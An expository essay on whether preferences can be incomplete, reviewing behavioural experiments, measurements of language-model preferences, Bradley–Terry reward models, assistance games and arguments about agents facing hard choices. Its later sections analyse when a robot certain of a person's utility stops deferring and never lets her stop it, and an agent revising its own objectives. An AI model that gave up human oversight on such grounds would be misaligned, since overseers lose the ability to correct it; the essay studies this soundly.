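### Letting people answer "I don't know"

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if it wasn't a verb and $11 if it was. Another paid $14 if it wasn't and $2 if it was. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know how they ranked them.

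People have little reason to answer such questions carefully unless money depends on their answers. But if the experimenters had tossed a coin whenever someone answered "I don't know", some participants might have given that answer because they liked the coin toss. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and later pick a gamble for them, ignoring any pair they said they couldn't rank. Participants learned little about how the algorithm worked, so the incentive depended on their trusting it, but they gave much the same answers under two quite different algorithms.

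About 39% of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but that answer made up only about 3% of all comparisons.

Most participants seem to have distinguished this answer from indifference. When the experimenters paired a gamble with itself, 93% called the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants also tended to call gambles the same when the payoffs were similar, and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were very different. We would expect this pattern if they lacked an exchange rate between money in one event and money in the other, as Ruth does between apples and oranges.

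Another of the paper's checks is less useful for this purpose. If someone can't rank gamble p against gamble r, she shouldn't prefer r to a gamble that pays more than p whatever happens. When participants stated a strict preference in such cases, they chose the better gamble 87% of the time. The figure was 89% for pairs they had called the same, so the check doesn't distinguish "I don't know" from "the same". A small improvement test would have to count how often people still said "I don't know" after p had improved.

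"I don't know" can also mean that a person lacks facts. Nielsen and Rigotti showed this by hiding some of the payoffs from 200 new participants. When asked to compare an option that paid either $14 or a hidden sum with one that paid either $14 or a different hidden sum, 36% said they didn't know. Presumably they would have preferred the option with the larger hidden sum if they had seen both sums.

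In the main experiment, participants knew the payoffs but not the odds. If not knowing the odds had caused their hesitation, telling them the odds should have removed it. About 300 further participants were told that the chance of the event was exactly one third or one half, and 37% of them still said "I don't know" at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the main cause is "imprecise tastes", meaning that people are unsure how much risk they want to take. Ignorance of the odds cannot explain these participants' answers, but ignorance of their own preferences still could. A participant might have no settled attitude to risk, or might have one that she could not identify in the ten seconds or so she spent on each question.

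Nielsen and Rigotti also gave participants the same pairs of gambles with only two permitted answers. In 14% of the cases where someone had stated a strict preference, she now chose the other gamble. If every reversal reveals a gap in the person's preferences that she was unaware of, 98% of participants have incomplete preferences.

Slips could produce almost the same figure. A person with complete preferences who had a 6% chance of slipping on each of 45 pairs would have a 94% chance of at least one reversal, since 1 − 0.94⁴⁵ ≈ 0.94. Slips are plausible because when one gamble paid more whatever the word was, participants stated a preference for it only 89% of the time.

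The pattern of reversals is better evidence of gaps in preferences than the number of reversals. Participants reversed most often on the pairs that others said they couldn't rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two halves of the experiment. Slips spread evenly over the pairs would not produce this pattern. But it could arise without any gaps if some pairs were harder to work out, leading some people to make mistakes and others to admit they didn't know.

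Forcing people to choose also made their choices less consistent. About 4.0% of forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences people stated when they could give other answers. This fits the earlier point that Ruth's choices across a gap can look contradictory without any error on her part.

### Paying to postpone

People lose little by saying "I don't know", so economists have also looked for people who will pay to avoid choosing. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants postpone a choice between a lottery and a sum of cash. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), a participant could commit to the lottery, commit to the cash, or keep both open for a week. Committing to either made its prizes slightly larger. If a participant kept both open anyway, the experimenters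 inferred a gap in her preferences.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment is the small improvement test with a delay, since an indifferent participant would have committed to one of the improved options. They report that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

But a person without a gap might also wait, if she expects to feel differently in a week. Suppose the cash is worth 4.5 to her, and the lottery will be worth 6 if she is feeling bold next week and 3 if she is feeling cautious, with equal chances of each. Committing to either today is worth 4.5 on average. Keeping both open is worth 5.25, because she can take the lottery if she is bold and the cash if she is cautious. She would therefore still wait if she were offered a bonus of 0.2 for committing. Cettolin and Riedl (2015) raise a similar objection in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, where they say that the design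 assumes a link between gaps and a preference for flexibility.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested postponement with real goods. Students at St Andrews saw every menu of two or more headsets from a set of five. The prices were similar, but one headset, for instance, was wireless and from a lesser-known brand, while others were basic models from famous brands. In one treatment, participants had to choose a headset from every menu, as is usual in such experiments. In the other, they could click "I'm not choosing now" instead. At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each participant, who made a final choice from it, and one participant in four won the headset they had chosen. Winners who had postponed on that menu lost £1 of their £7 in the first experiment and 50p of their £8 in the second.

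An indifferent participant has no reason to pay, since she can take any of the headsets she likes best for free. In the first experiment, participants could try on the headsets before their final choice, so they might have paid to postpone in order to learn more about them. The second experiment removed that possibility, and the rate of postponement did not differ significantly between the two. About a third of participants postponed at least once, and those who did postponed on nearly half of the menus.

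The first experiment also included menus with a single headset, and 58 participants chose to postpone on at least one of these. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, which kept 86 people from that treatment, and say that including them would not weaken the results. But if so many people postponed when they had nothing to compare, some of the other postponements probably had little to do with gaps either. People may have wanted to try the headsets, misunderstood the rules, or just put things off.

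The choices that people did make are better evidence. Across the two experiments, 71% of the participants who could postpone never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Part of this difference is automatic, because someone who makes fewer choices has fewer chances to contradict herself. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of randomly generated choosers who would have passed the same test. This changed the scores to 61% and 57%, reducing the difference from 14 percentage points to about 4.

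They also gave participants a questionnaire on how indecisive they were in general:

| Never contradicted themselves | Least indecisive third | Most indecisive third |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 70% | 47% |
| Could postpone | 72% | 78% |

Indecisive people were no less consistent than others when they could decline to choose from some menus. This counts against the idea that they are just careless, and suggests that forcing them to choose causes many of their inconsistent choices.

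Postponing a choice doesn't show whether people lack a preference or just don't know what it is. A participant in the second experiment who paid 50p to postpone would learn nothing new about the headsets, so she must have expected more thought to help, unless she only wanted to put off an unpleasant task. She might have been hoping to find a preference or to form one. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found some evidence that people who had to choose became more consistent during the session without receiving new information. These people may also have been discovering preferences they already had or forming new ones.

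### Letting a coin decide

Psy-Kosh assumed that a person who leaves a choice to a coin is indifferent. Cettolin and Riedl designed an experiment in which indifference could explain only one coin toss per person.

In one experiment, 55 people, mostly students at Maastricht, chose between two urns, each holding 100 balls that were either red or black. Participants picked a winning colour and would receive €15 if they drew it. They knew how many balls of each colour were in Urn A, but not in Urn B. They made 21 decisions, and the number of winning balls in Urn A changed by five between decisions. Each time, they could choose either urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

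Here the five extra winning balls are the small improvement. If someone leaves the choice to the device both when Urn A has 40 winning balls and when it has 45, she is not indifferent, even if she ticked a box saying she is.

Cettolin and Riedl set aside 20 people who had made plainly bad choices, such as taking Urn B when Urn A was certain to win. Of the remaining 35, 48% used the random device at least twice. The researchers then tested other explanations for this. Separate choices among 33 lotteries showed that only 3 of these 17 people distorted probabilities badly enough to miss the difference between a 40% and a 45% chance. A second experiment tested whether people were making mistakes when two options were close in value. It replaced Urn B with a certain €7.50, which should have produced just as many such mistakes, but 90% of participants used the device at most once.

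A third experiment raised the prize for Urn B to €20. Suppose someone thinks the chance of winning from Urn B is between 33% and 47% and can't narrow it down. With equal prizes, she has a gap when Urn A has 35, 40 or 45 winning balls. If Urn B pays a third more and she values money in proportion to its amount, she has a gap when Urn A has between 45 and 60. The participants' coin tosses did shift towards higher numbers of winning balls in Urn A, but the total number of tosses did not rise significantly.

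None of this rules out hedging. People may dislike the unknown urn but feel less exposed if a coin might give them the other one, and so want the toss. That would be a complete but unusual preference, in which a mixture of two options is better than either. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), the published version of the work, added an experiment to separate the two explanations. Of the people who had repeatedly chosen the coin toss, about half behaved as if they had gaps in their preferences, about a third as if they wanted to randomise, and the rest in a way that fitted both. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who wanted to randomise would pay a little for the toss, while those with gaps would not, because they used the coin only for lack of a better way to choose.

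Half of the participants used the device repeatedly, and half of those behaved as if they had gaps, so the experiments suggest that about a quarter of people have them. These gaps come from not knowing what is in an urn, so they are more like the gap DiGiovanni ascribes to altruists than like Ruth's, and anyone could close them by counting the balls.

### Asking the same question again

People often change their answers when an experimenter repeats a question later in a session. They may have forgotten what they said or stopped paying attention. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that researchers often treat such changes as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences.

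To rule out forgetting as an explanation for changed answers, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, repeated some questions several times in a row and told participants about the repetition. Their 2022 overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, reports that 71% of participants still gave different answers. People who change their answer when they know they are answering the same question three times in a row are probably doing it on purpose.

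Indifference would explain this, but not why many participants were also willing to pay a small sum for a random choice. Neither an indifferent person nor anyone who maximises expected utility would pay for one. If someone values one option at 5 and the other at 4, a fair coin toss between them is worth 4.5 to her, less than she would get by choosing the first.

*Ranges of Randomization*, by the same two economists, kept one lottery fixed while steadily improving the alternative, and let people choose the odds with which a device would pick between them. Many people kept randomising over a wide range of improvements. This rules out exact indifference for the same reason as the urns do. But the paper acknowledges that the result could reflect either a gap in preferences or a complete preference for mixtures, which would violate the independence axiom.

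More recent experiments reach different conclusions about how often people randomise because of gaps in their preferences. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) worked out which choices a wide range of complete preferences could produce, and treated any other choice as a sign that the person couldn't rank the options. It found that even flexible models of complete preferences often failed to fit, and concluded that people randomise because of indifference, hedging and gaps. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney) also set out to separate the rival explanations. It attributes only a small share of randomising to gaps and hedging, and most of it to stochastic choice, in which what a person chooses varies from one moment to the next. If Adeney is right, most people who change their answers have neither a lasting gap nor one fixed preference to discover.

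### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people contradicted themselves in a predictable direction. Participants compared a gamble with a good chance of a small prize to one with a small chance of a large prize. A 90% chance of $4 and a 10% chance of $40 would be such a pair. Many chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. If a person prefers whichever gamble she values more, the two answers can't both reflect her preference.

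Economists suspected that the participants had too little at stake, or were bargaining when they named a price. David Grether and Charles Plott tested these and other explanations in 1979 and found that the reversals persisted. Random slips don't explain them well either, because slips would produce reversals in both directions about equally often.

One interpretation is that people have no ranking of the gambles until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever the question makes prominent. A question about price draws attention to the size of the prize, and a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. But people might instead have a preference that one of the questions measures badly. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that most reversals came from people overpricing the long shot. That is compatible with people having a stable preference that their choices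 reflect and their prices distort. In the same year, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu found that reversals became much rarer once experimenters used trades to take money from inconsistent participants. The participants could have been learning to report an existing preference or settling on a new one to protect their money.

In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenters then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap it for the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

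Johansson and Hall's group later found that people who had accepted a swap were more likely to choose the originally rejected face when they saw the pair again. The experimenters had influenced this later preference by deciding which face to hand over. The first choice is harder to interpret. An indifferent person might accept the swap, but so might someone with a weak preference who had forgotten which face she picked. The invented reasons show that people can be wrong about why they chose something, but not that they had no preference when they chose.

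Attempts to repeat the effect with political opinions have given mixed results. In Sweden, people who accepted altered answers to a survey also changed how they said they would vote. In Argentina, Andrés Rieznik and colleagues found in 2017 that people also accepted altered answers, but their voting intentions didn't change. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in their own, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. This suggests that they retained some trace of their original opinion, as someone unaware of their own preference would.

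The experiments therefore differ in how well they exclude indifference:

| Behaviour | Does it exclude indifference? | Other explanations besides a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "I don't know" rather than "the same" | Mostly, if people use the words as intended | Missing facts, an unknown preference |
| Postponing, although committing pays more | Yes | Expecting to feel differently, hoping to find a preference |
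| Using a coin at several different odds | Yes | Hedging |
| Changing one's answer to a repeated question | No, unless people pay to randomise | Hedging, changing tastes |
| Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher | Yes, if the pattern is systematic | Badly reported preferences |
| Accepting a swapped photograph | No | Forgetting, a weak preference |

Another way to separate ties from gaps is to let people choose several options at once, since someone who is indifferent between two options can select both. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* used this method and found that stable preferences with ties, gaps or both explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants well. The choices of the other 40% or so fit none of the models, so it is hard to say what preferences they had.

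None of these designs rules out an unknown preference. To rule one out, an experimenter would need evidence from before the questioning began, such as the sealed predictions that Ines's friend could have made.

### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties with a language model. They can ask it the same question in a thousand separate conversations, and it will not remember its earlier answers. They can also vary the order in which it considers the options, which nobody could do with Ines's search for a flat.

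*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, argues that language models' choices fit an internally consistent utility function, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. The researchers describe two outcomes, A and B, and ask the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They ask about each pair in both orders. They then represent the utility of each outcome x by a bell curve with mean μₓ and standard deviation σₓ, and look for the values that best predict the answers:

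P(the model chooses x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of 50% and a large positive difference into one close to 100%.

The method requires a model to answer with a letter even if it has no preference. If the model always picks whichever outcome comes first, it chooses each outcome half the time over the two orders, and the formula treats the outcomes as equally good. The formula would do the same if the model were indifferent, had a gap in its preferences, or had not understood the question.

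A good fit does not show that a model's preferences are complete either. Suppose a model has the same preferences as Ruth and chooses at random across its gaps. It always takes X⁺ over X, which is the same basket with one apple fewer, but it takes Y half the time against either. Now give the three baskets these values:

| Basket | Mean utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.1 |
| X⁺ | 1 | 0.1 |
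| Y | 0.5 | 10 |

The formula predicts that the model will choose X⁺ over X almost every time, X over Y 48% of the time, and X⁺ over Y 52% of the time. These predictions are very close to the model's actual choices. The formula fits the gap by giving Y a large standard deviation, and a researcher who looked only at the means would conclude that the model ranks Y between the other two. Choices that fit such a formula are good evidence that a model has many strict preferences that rarely contradict one another, but they are not evidence that it has a preference, or is indifferent, between every pair.

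### Answers that change with the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that some of these apparent preferences belong to the models. They examined surveys that researchers use to decide which culture's values a model's answers most resemble. These surveys assume that a model's answers don't depend on the design of the test, that its answers on a few issues predict its answers on others, and that a prompt can reliably make it represent a particular culture. Khan and colleagues tested these assumptions on leading models, using direct questions and indirect tests. Answers varied with the format of the question, agreement with a culture on some issues didn't predict agreement on others, and prompts had erratic effects.

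This might mean that the models had no preferences on these matters, or that they had some and the surveys measured them badly. Li (2026) allows for both in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a review of criticisms of preference-based methods, and points out that standard tests may be too sensitive to small changes in method to measure even stable values reliably. A survey with a fixed scale also can't show whether a model lacks a preference, because a model that picks the middle of the scale may be indifferent, have no view, or be avoiding a controversial subject.

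The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. *Utility Engineering* finds that answers to questions of one form are consistent with each other, and Khan and colleagues find inconsistency between answers to questions of different forms. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants showed the same combination. A person could always choose the safer gamble and always set a higher price on the riskier one, and each set of answers would fit its own ranking. Consistency alone would give no reason to treat one ranking rather than the other as her preference. The two papers on language models also cover different subjects, so a model might have stable preferences about outcomes and none about the questions in a cultural survey.

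The character a model is playing may matter as well. According to Li, a 2024 paper by Rozen and colleagues found that models' answers matched the structure of human values only when the prompt described a person for the model to play. Without such a description, the answers seemed to depend on the prompt. On a dispositional account, one could say that the model has a preference relative to each character. Then the question "Which does this model prefer?" would have no single answer until somebody specified the character, and repeating the question would not help.

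Repeating a question is also less informative with a model than with a person, because the researchers control how random the model's answers are. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and a setting called temperature determines how often it chooses the most probable one. Suppose a model gives A 60% and B 40%. At a temperature of 1, it will choose A 60% of the time. At 0.5, it will choose A about 69% of the time, since 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69, and at 0 it will choose A every time. If a preference is a reliable choice, as in Thornley's definition, the model has a preference at one setting and lacks it at another, although nothing it has learned has changed. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the probabilities, but they then have to decide how far apart the probabilities must be to count as a preference.

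### Letting a model refuse

We learn more from tests in which a model can refuse a task than from tests that make it choose one. The AI company Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Opus 4 included a welfare assessment. One experiment offered the model pairs of tasks and compared its preferences among them with its preference for doing no task. The model preferred opting out to doing many of the harmful tasks.

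The assessment also compared such preferences with what the model did in simulated conversations that it could end. It tended to end conversations with users who kept asking for harmful content, which was consistent with its choices among tasks. This is better evidence of a preference than a stated answer alone, because two quite different tests gave consistent results. On Guala's account, this pattern would count as a preference even if it came from training the model to refuse harmful requests, since a preference can have any cause. On Hausman's account, someone would also have to show that the model had made an overall comparison of the options.

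Opting out of two tasks does not show that a model cannot rank them. A model that refuses to write either of two threatening letters may rank both below doing nothing and still have a clear preference about which letter is worse. It might equally prefer either of two pleasant tasks to doing nothing, yet be unable to rank the two tasks. The option to refuse adds a third thing to rank without letting the model report that it cannot rank the first two.

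A researcher could offer a language model Nielsen and Rigotti's four answers: choose the first task, choose the second, call them exactly equal, or say that it doesn't know how it ranks them. She could then improve one task slightly, in a way the model's other choices show it prefers, and ask again. If the model keeps saying that it doesn't know, it isn't behaving as if it were indifferent. Its words alone would still be weak evidence, because language models learn from text in which people often say that they don't know what they want. The researcher would need to check whether the pairs of tasks that the model says it can't rank are also the pairs where its choices change with the wording, order or format.

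## What preference learning infers when there is no preference

Developers who train language models on human judgements rarely let people answer that they cannot rank two options. Usually a worker sees two replies to the same request and has to mark the better one. The developers use these marks to fit a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score, and then train the language model to write replies that score highly. This method, the best-known form of preference learning, treats each mark as evidence of a preference the worker already had, even when the worker had none.

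### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score r, and the chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

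Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her short story is any good. Reply A is frank and contains a spelling mistake. Reply A⁺ is A with the mistake corrected. Reply B is kinder and vaguer. Workers choose A⁺ over A 95% of the time, but split evenly between A and B and between A⁺ and B.

No scores fit all three results. The even splits require A and A⁺ each to have the same score as B, so the formula predicts an even split between A⁺ and A too. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general condition for when scores can reproduce people's choices exactly. For three options, it implies that the odds of choosing A⁺ over A must equal the odds of A⁺ over B multiplied by the odds of B over A. Here the odds of A⁺ over A are 19, but the product is 1.

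Training still produces scores. If the workers make each comparison equally often, the best fit puts B halfway between A and A⁺, so we can score B at 0, A⁺ at x and A at −x. Raising x improves the fit to the comparison between A⁺ and A but worsens the fit to the other two. These effects balance when σ(2x) + σ(x) = 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45, which gives x ≈ 0.663.

| Comparison | Workers choose the first | The fitted scores predict |
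|---|---|---|
| A⁺ or A | 95% | 79% |
| A⁺ or B | 50% | 66% |
| B or A | 50% | 66% |

The reward model ranks the corrected frank reply above the kind one, and the kind one above the misspelt frank one, although the workers showed neither preference. A language model that always gave the higher-scoring reply would choose the corrected frank reply over the kind one.

Collecting more answers doesn't help. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to people's actual choices, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The size of the invented preference therefore depends on how often the developers ask about each pair, even when the workers' habits of choice stay the same. If the developers ask about A⁺ and A ten times as often as about each of the other pairs, the predicted chance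 of choosing A⁺ over B rises to about 78%. If they never ask about A⁺ and A, all three replies get the same score, and the spelling makes no difference.

### What an even split can mean

The even splits don't show that any worker has a preferential gap, since half the workers might firmly prefer frankness and the other half kindness. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists disagreement between workers as one way real data violate the Bradley–Terry assumption. It cites a proof that comparisons of two replies cannot reveal the workers' mix of preferences, and that rankings of three or more are needed.

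Even those rankings might not separate disagreement between people from gaps in one person's preferences. Ruth ranks the fruit baskets X⁺, X, Y under one of her two weightings and Y, X⁺, X under the other. If she picked a weighting at random each time someone asked, her rankings would look like those of a crowd divided between two firm opinions. A researcher could tell the two cases apart by asking the same people again a week later, since members of the crowd would repeat their rankings and Ruth often would not.

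One way to avoid inventing a preference is to stop using scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) models the probability of each choice directly, so it can represent patterns that no scores fit. It then chooses the language model's replies through a game in which two players each offer a reply, and the reply that people prefer wins. In the simplest version of this game, a player who offers A⁺, B or any mixture of them never loses more than half the time on average. A player who sometimes offers A loses more than half the time on average to an opponent who always offers A⁺. The method would therefore reject the misspelt reply and leave the choice between frankness and kindness open.

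Developers can also give people more answers to choose from. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) adds a tie to the Bradley–Terry formula. This suits indifference, but the formula makes a tie most likely when two options have equal scores. If workers marked both A and A⁺ as tied with B, training would again bring the scores of A and A⁺ closer together.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow four answers when comparing two options: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. They note that researchers commonly attribute a failure to choose to irrationality and discard it. If the chatbot's developers did this, and every worker declined to compare B with the frank replies, the remaining data would contain no information about how B ranks. The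 reward model would still give B a score by generalising from other replies.

In Drago and colleagues' model, each option has a utility for each of several objectives. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's lead on each. Each answer then gets a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score:

- first better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equivalent: α
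- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

Training estimates α, β and γ along with the utilities. Suppose that α and γ are 1 and β is 0, and use the values that Ruth's two weightings give her baskets:

| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X⁺ and X | 47% | 2% | 29% | 21% |
| X and Y | 1% | 11% | 7% | 82% |
| X⁺ and Y | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |

The likeliest answer is the right one in each row, and adding an apple to X doesn't produce a preference over Y.

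This model is harder to train. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets some basic requirements has a convex training problem, so training can get stuck on a fit that isn't the best. The developers must also know how many objectives people have in mind. The model covers people who cannot choose because their objectives conflict, but not people who find the question unclear.

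### An assistant that is uncertain what people want

A reward model gives each reply a single score, which is then treated as correct. Some researchers would prefer an AI system that tracks its own uncertainty. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistance game as one in which a robot acts on behalf of a human but is initially uncertain about the human's payoff function. The robot learns about this function by watching what the human does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ candidate payoff functions.

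The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to let the human stop it. Suppose it thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, but asking first is worth 5, because she will allow the plan if it is worth 10 and stop it if it is worth −6. If the robot is instead certain that the plan is worth 2, and thinks she would stop it by mistake one time in ten, asking is worth only 1.8, so it goes ahead without asking.

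The robot considers only complete payoff functions. If the human has a gap in her preferences, none of these candidates is true, but Bayesian updating still shifts the robot's belief towards whichever one best predicts her choices. Suppose the candidates are sets of Bradley–Terry scores, and one woman chooses among the three replies as the workers did because she has no preference between frankness and kindness. The robot's belief will converge on the scores in the worked example.

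The robot quickly comes to favour those fitted scores over the hypothesis that all three replies are equally good. Each round of three questions, one for each pair, typically multiplies the odds in favour of the scores by about 1.33. After 20 rounds the odds are about 290 to one, and after 100 about two trillion to one. The robot is then almost certain that she prefers A⁺ to B, and it interprets every choice of B over A⁺ as a mistake.

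Some versions of the game let the human change her mind. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), her preference can be different in every round, but it always comes from a known set. This could describe Ruth as switching between her two weightings. On that description, a robot that brought her basket Y while the first weighting applied would have made a mistake, because that weighting favours X, even though Ruth herself would have no complaint.

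### The case for incomplete preferences in assistance games

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon use this kind of misreading to argue that assistance games must allow for gaps in preferences. They model a human with two utility functions and no fixed way of combining them. When she has to choose, she weights the two, and the weights vary slightly from one occasion to the next. For example, Ruth would take X over Y only if she gave her first weighting more than 80% of the total weight, and X⁺ over Y only if she gave it more than 50%. If that weight crossed one of these thresholds between occasions, she would reverse the corresponding choice.

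The robot sees only that the person sometimes reverses her choices. Benavoli and colleagues show that her choices look to the robot like those of someone who makes random errors while following a single utility function, a fixed average of her two utility functions. The apparent errors grow with the conflict between the two. The researchers count her as rational because she never reverses a choice when both functions agree, but the robot infers that she is often wrong about her own preferences. If the robot is also certain of what she wants, it will never defer to her.

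They conclude that collecting comparisons by making people choose is "flawed from the start". They propose letting the human say that she cannot compare two acts, and having the robot learn several utility functions at once. In one of their examples, a program recovered two hidden functions from 100 simulated choices in which the chooser could keep more than one option. The robot can then rank one of its actions above another only when it is better across the whole set of functions. Under this approach, deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting alone, whether or not the robot is certain of her utilities.

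This supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. The proof that the robot avoids supervision applies to a robot that is certain of the human's utility. By the paper's own results, a robot that remains uncertain may still find it best to defer to a person who makes errors, even if it wrongly assumes that her preferences are complete. But a robot with that assumption may not remain uncertain for long, as the odds of two trillion to one suggest. Even with the remedy, a robot that finds no action better than deferring may defer, but it may have no reason to prefer deferring over acting alone. Benavoli and colleagues say that such a robot stays undecided and does nothing, but a designer would have to arrange for that separately.

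### Agents that never find a choice hard

*AI Agents and Hard Choices*, by the philosopher Kangyu Wang, argues that the problem affects any agent that works by optimising, not only those that learn from comparisons. Such an agent can handle several objectives in two ways. One is to weight each objective and add up the results, as the planning software in a self-driving car does with safety, comfort and progress. The total is a utility function, which cannot represent a gap in the agent's preferences.

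Or the agent can list the Pareto-optimal options, which are those for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Researchers who studied how far to transport donated livers used this method to rule out bad policies, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Wang agrees that the method is useful for this, but it doesn't identify gaps. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto-optimal, since only one of them provides cake, yet nobody finds that choice hard. Paul's baskets X and Y are also both Pareto-optimal, because one has more apples and the other more oranges, and he is exactly indifferent between them. So two options can both be on the list whether the agent strictly prefers one, is indifferent between them or has a gap.

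Drago and colleagues' model avoids part of this objection. If γ is about 0.35 and β is 0, a preference becomes more likely than incomparability once the gain on one objective is about three times the loss on the other, so the model would easily rank preventing the Holocaust above the cake. But it can set that threshold correctly only if people have given it informative answers.

Wang derives three problems for alignment, the first of which he calls the blockage problem. A panel of ethicists might agree, without any doubt, that several ways of weighing efficiency against fairness are permissible and that none is uniquely correct. An agent that needs one set of weights cannot be aligned with that verdict. More research into the ethicists' views would not help, because they have already stated them.

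The untrustworthiness problem concerns how people feel about delegating decisions. If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we would suspect something was wrong with him, and Wang thinks we have similar reason to hesitate over an agent that finds no choice hard. This argument is the least persuasive of the three. A surgeon who decides quickly may have thought about such cases before, and an agent could display hesitation without having gaps. Wang also grants that people have long relied on ordinary software that never finds a choice hard.

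The unreliability problem is that a person's choices are poor evidence of her values when she has gaps in her preferences. If a traveller books Lisbon, she may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or formed a preference only after thinking it over. A record of her bookings looks the same in each case. Wang doubts that adding "incommensurable" as a survey answer can fix this, because people would need training to distinguish it from indifference and uncertainty, and a small group of trained experts would not represent everyone else. Nielsen and Rigotti's study gives some reason to be more optimistic about distinguishing gaps from indifference, but not about distinguishing them from unknown preferences.

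### An agent with several sets of weights

Wang suggests designing a machine around the kind of set of utility functions that described Ruth. The agent would have many reward functions that weigh the objectives slightly differently, and it would identify a choice as hard whenever those functions ranked different options first.

Wang presents this as a conceptual sketch and has not tested it. Developers could not build such an agent just by training several reward models on the same comparisons. With enough data, all the models would converge on the scores in the worked example and agree that A⁺ beats B. With too little data, the models might disagree, but this would be due to a lack of evidence rather than a gap in anyone's preferences. Someone therefore has to decide which weights to include.

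Wang holds that the weights should be those a person could permissibly use, an idea he takes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. But suppose Ines firmly prefers one of two flats, though it would be permissible to prefer either. An agent using these weights to choose for her would treat the choice as hard, even though she does not find it hard.

An agent that could identify hard choices might still be unable to resolve them. Wang uses "resolve" to mean forming a preference through deliberation, without learning new facts. Sartre's student changes himself when he decides what matters most to him, whereas tossing a coin would leave him as torn as before. Wang says no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives in this way. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but within a framework that people designed for their own purposes.

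Wang takes this as a fact about current systems and does not try to prove that it will last. He is also unsure whether anyone should want it to change. An agent that can revise its objectives to settle a hard choice might revise them in ways people would regret, and there may be some trade-offs that only people should make. The alternatives are to hand the choice to a person or to pick at random. A person may be too slow, and Wang thinks an agent that picks at random may be harder to hold accountable.

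If the choice belongs to Ruth, an agent that deliberates until it prefers Y to X has formed a preference of its own, but it has no better grounds than before for saying that Ruth prefers Y.

### In defence of scores

A chatbot has to say something, and a self-driving car has to take some path. Wang accepts that in driving, algorithmic trading and some medical settings, an agent that stopped whenever it found a choice hard would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. A defender of reward models can add that a score can be useful without being true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the Bradley–Terry model as a "local approximation" to a complex process of feedback, and a reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring instrument.

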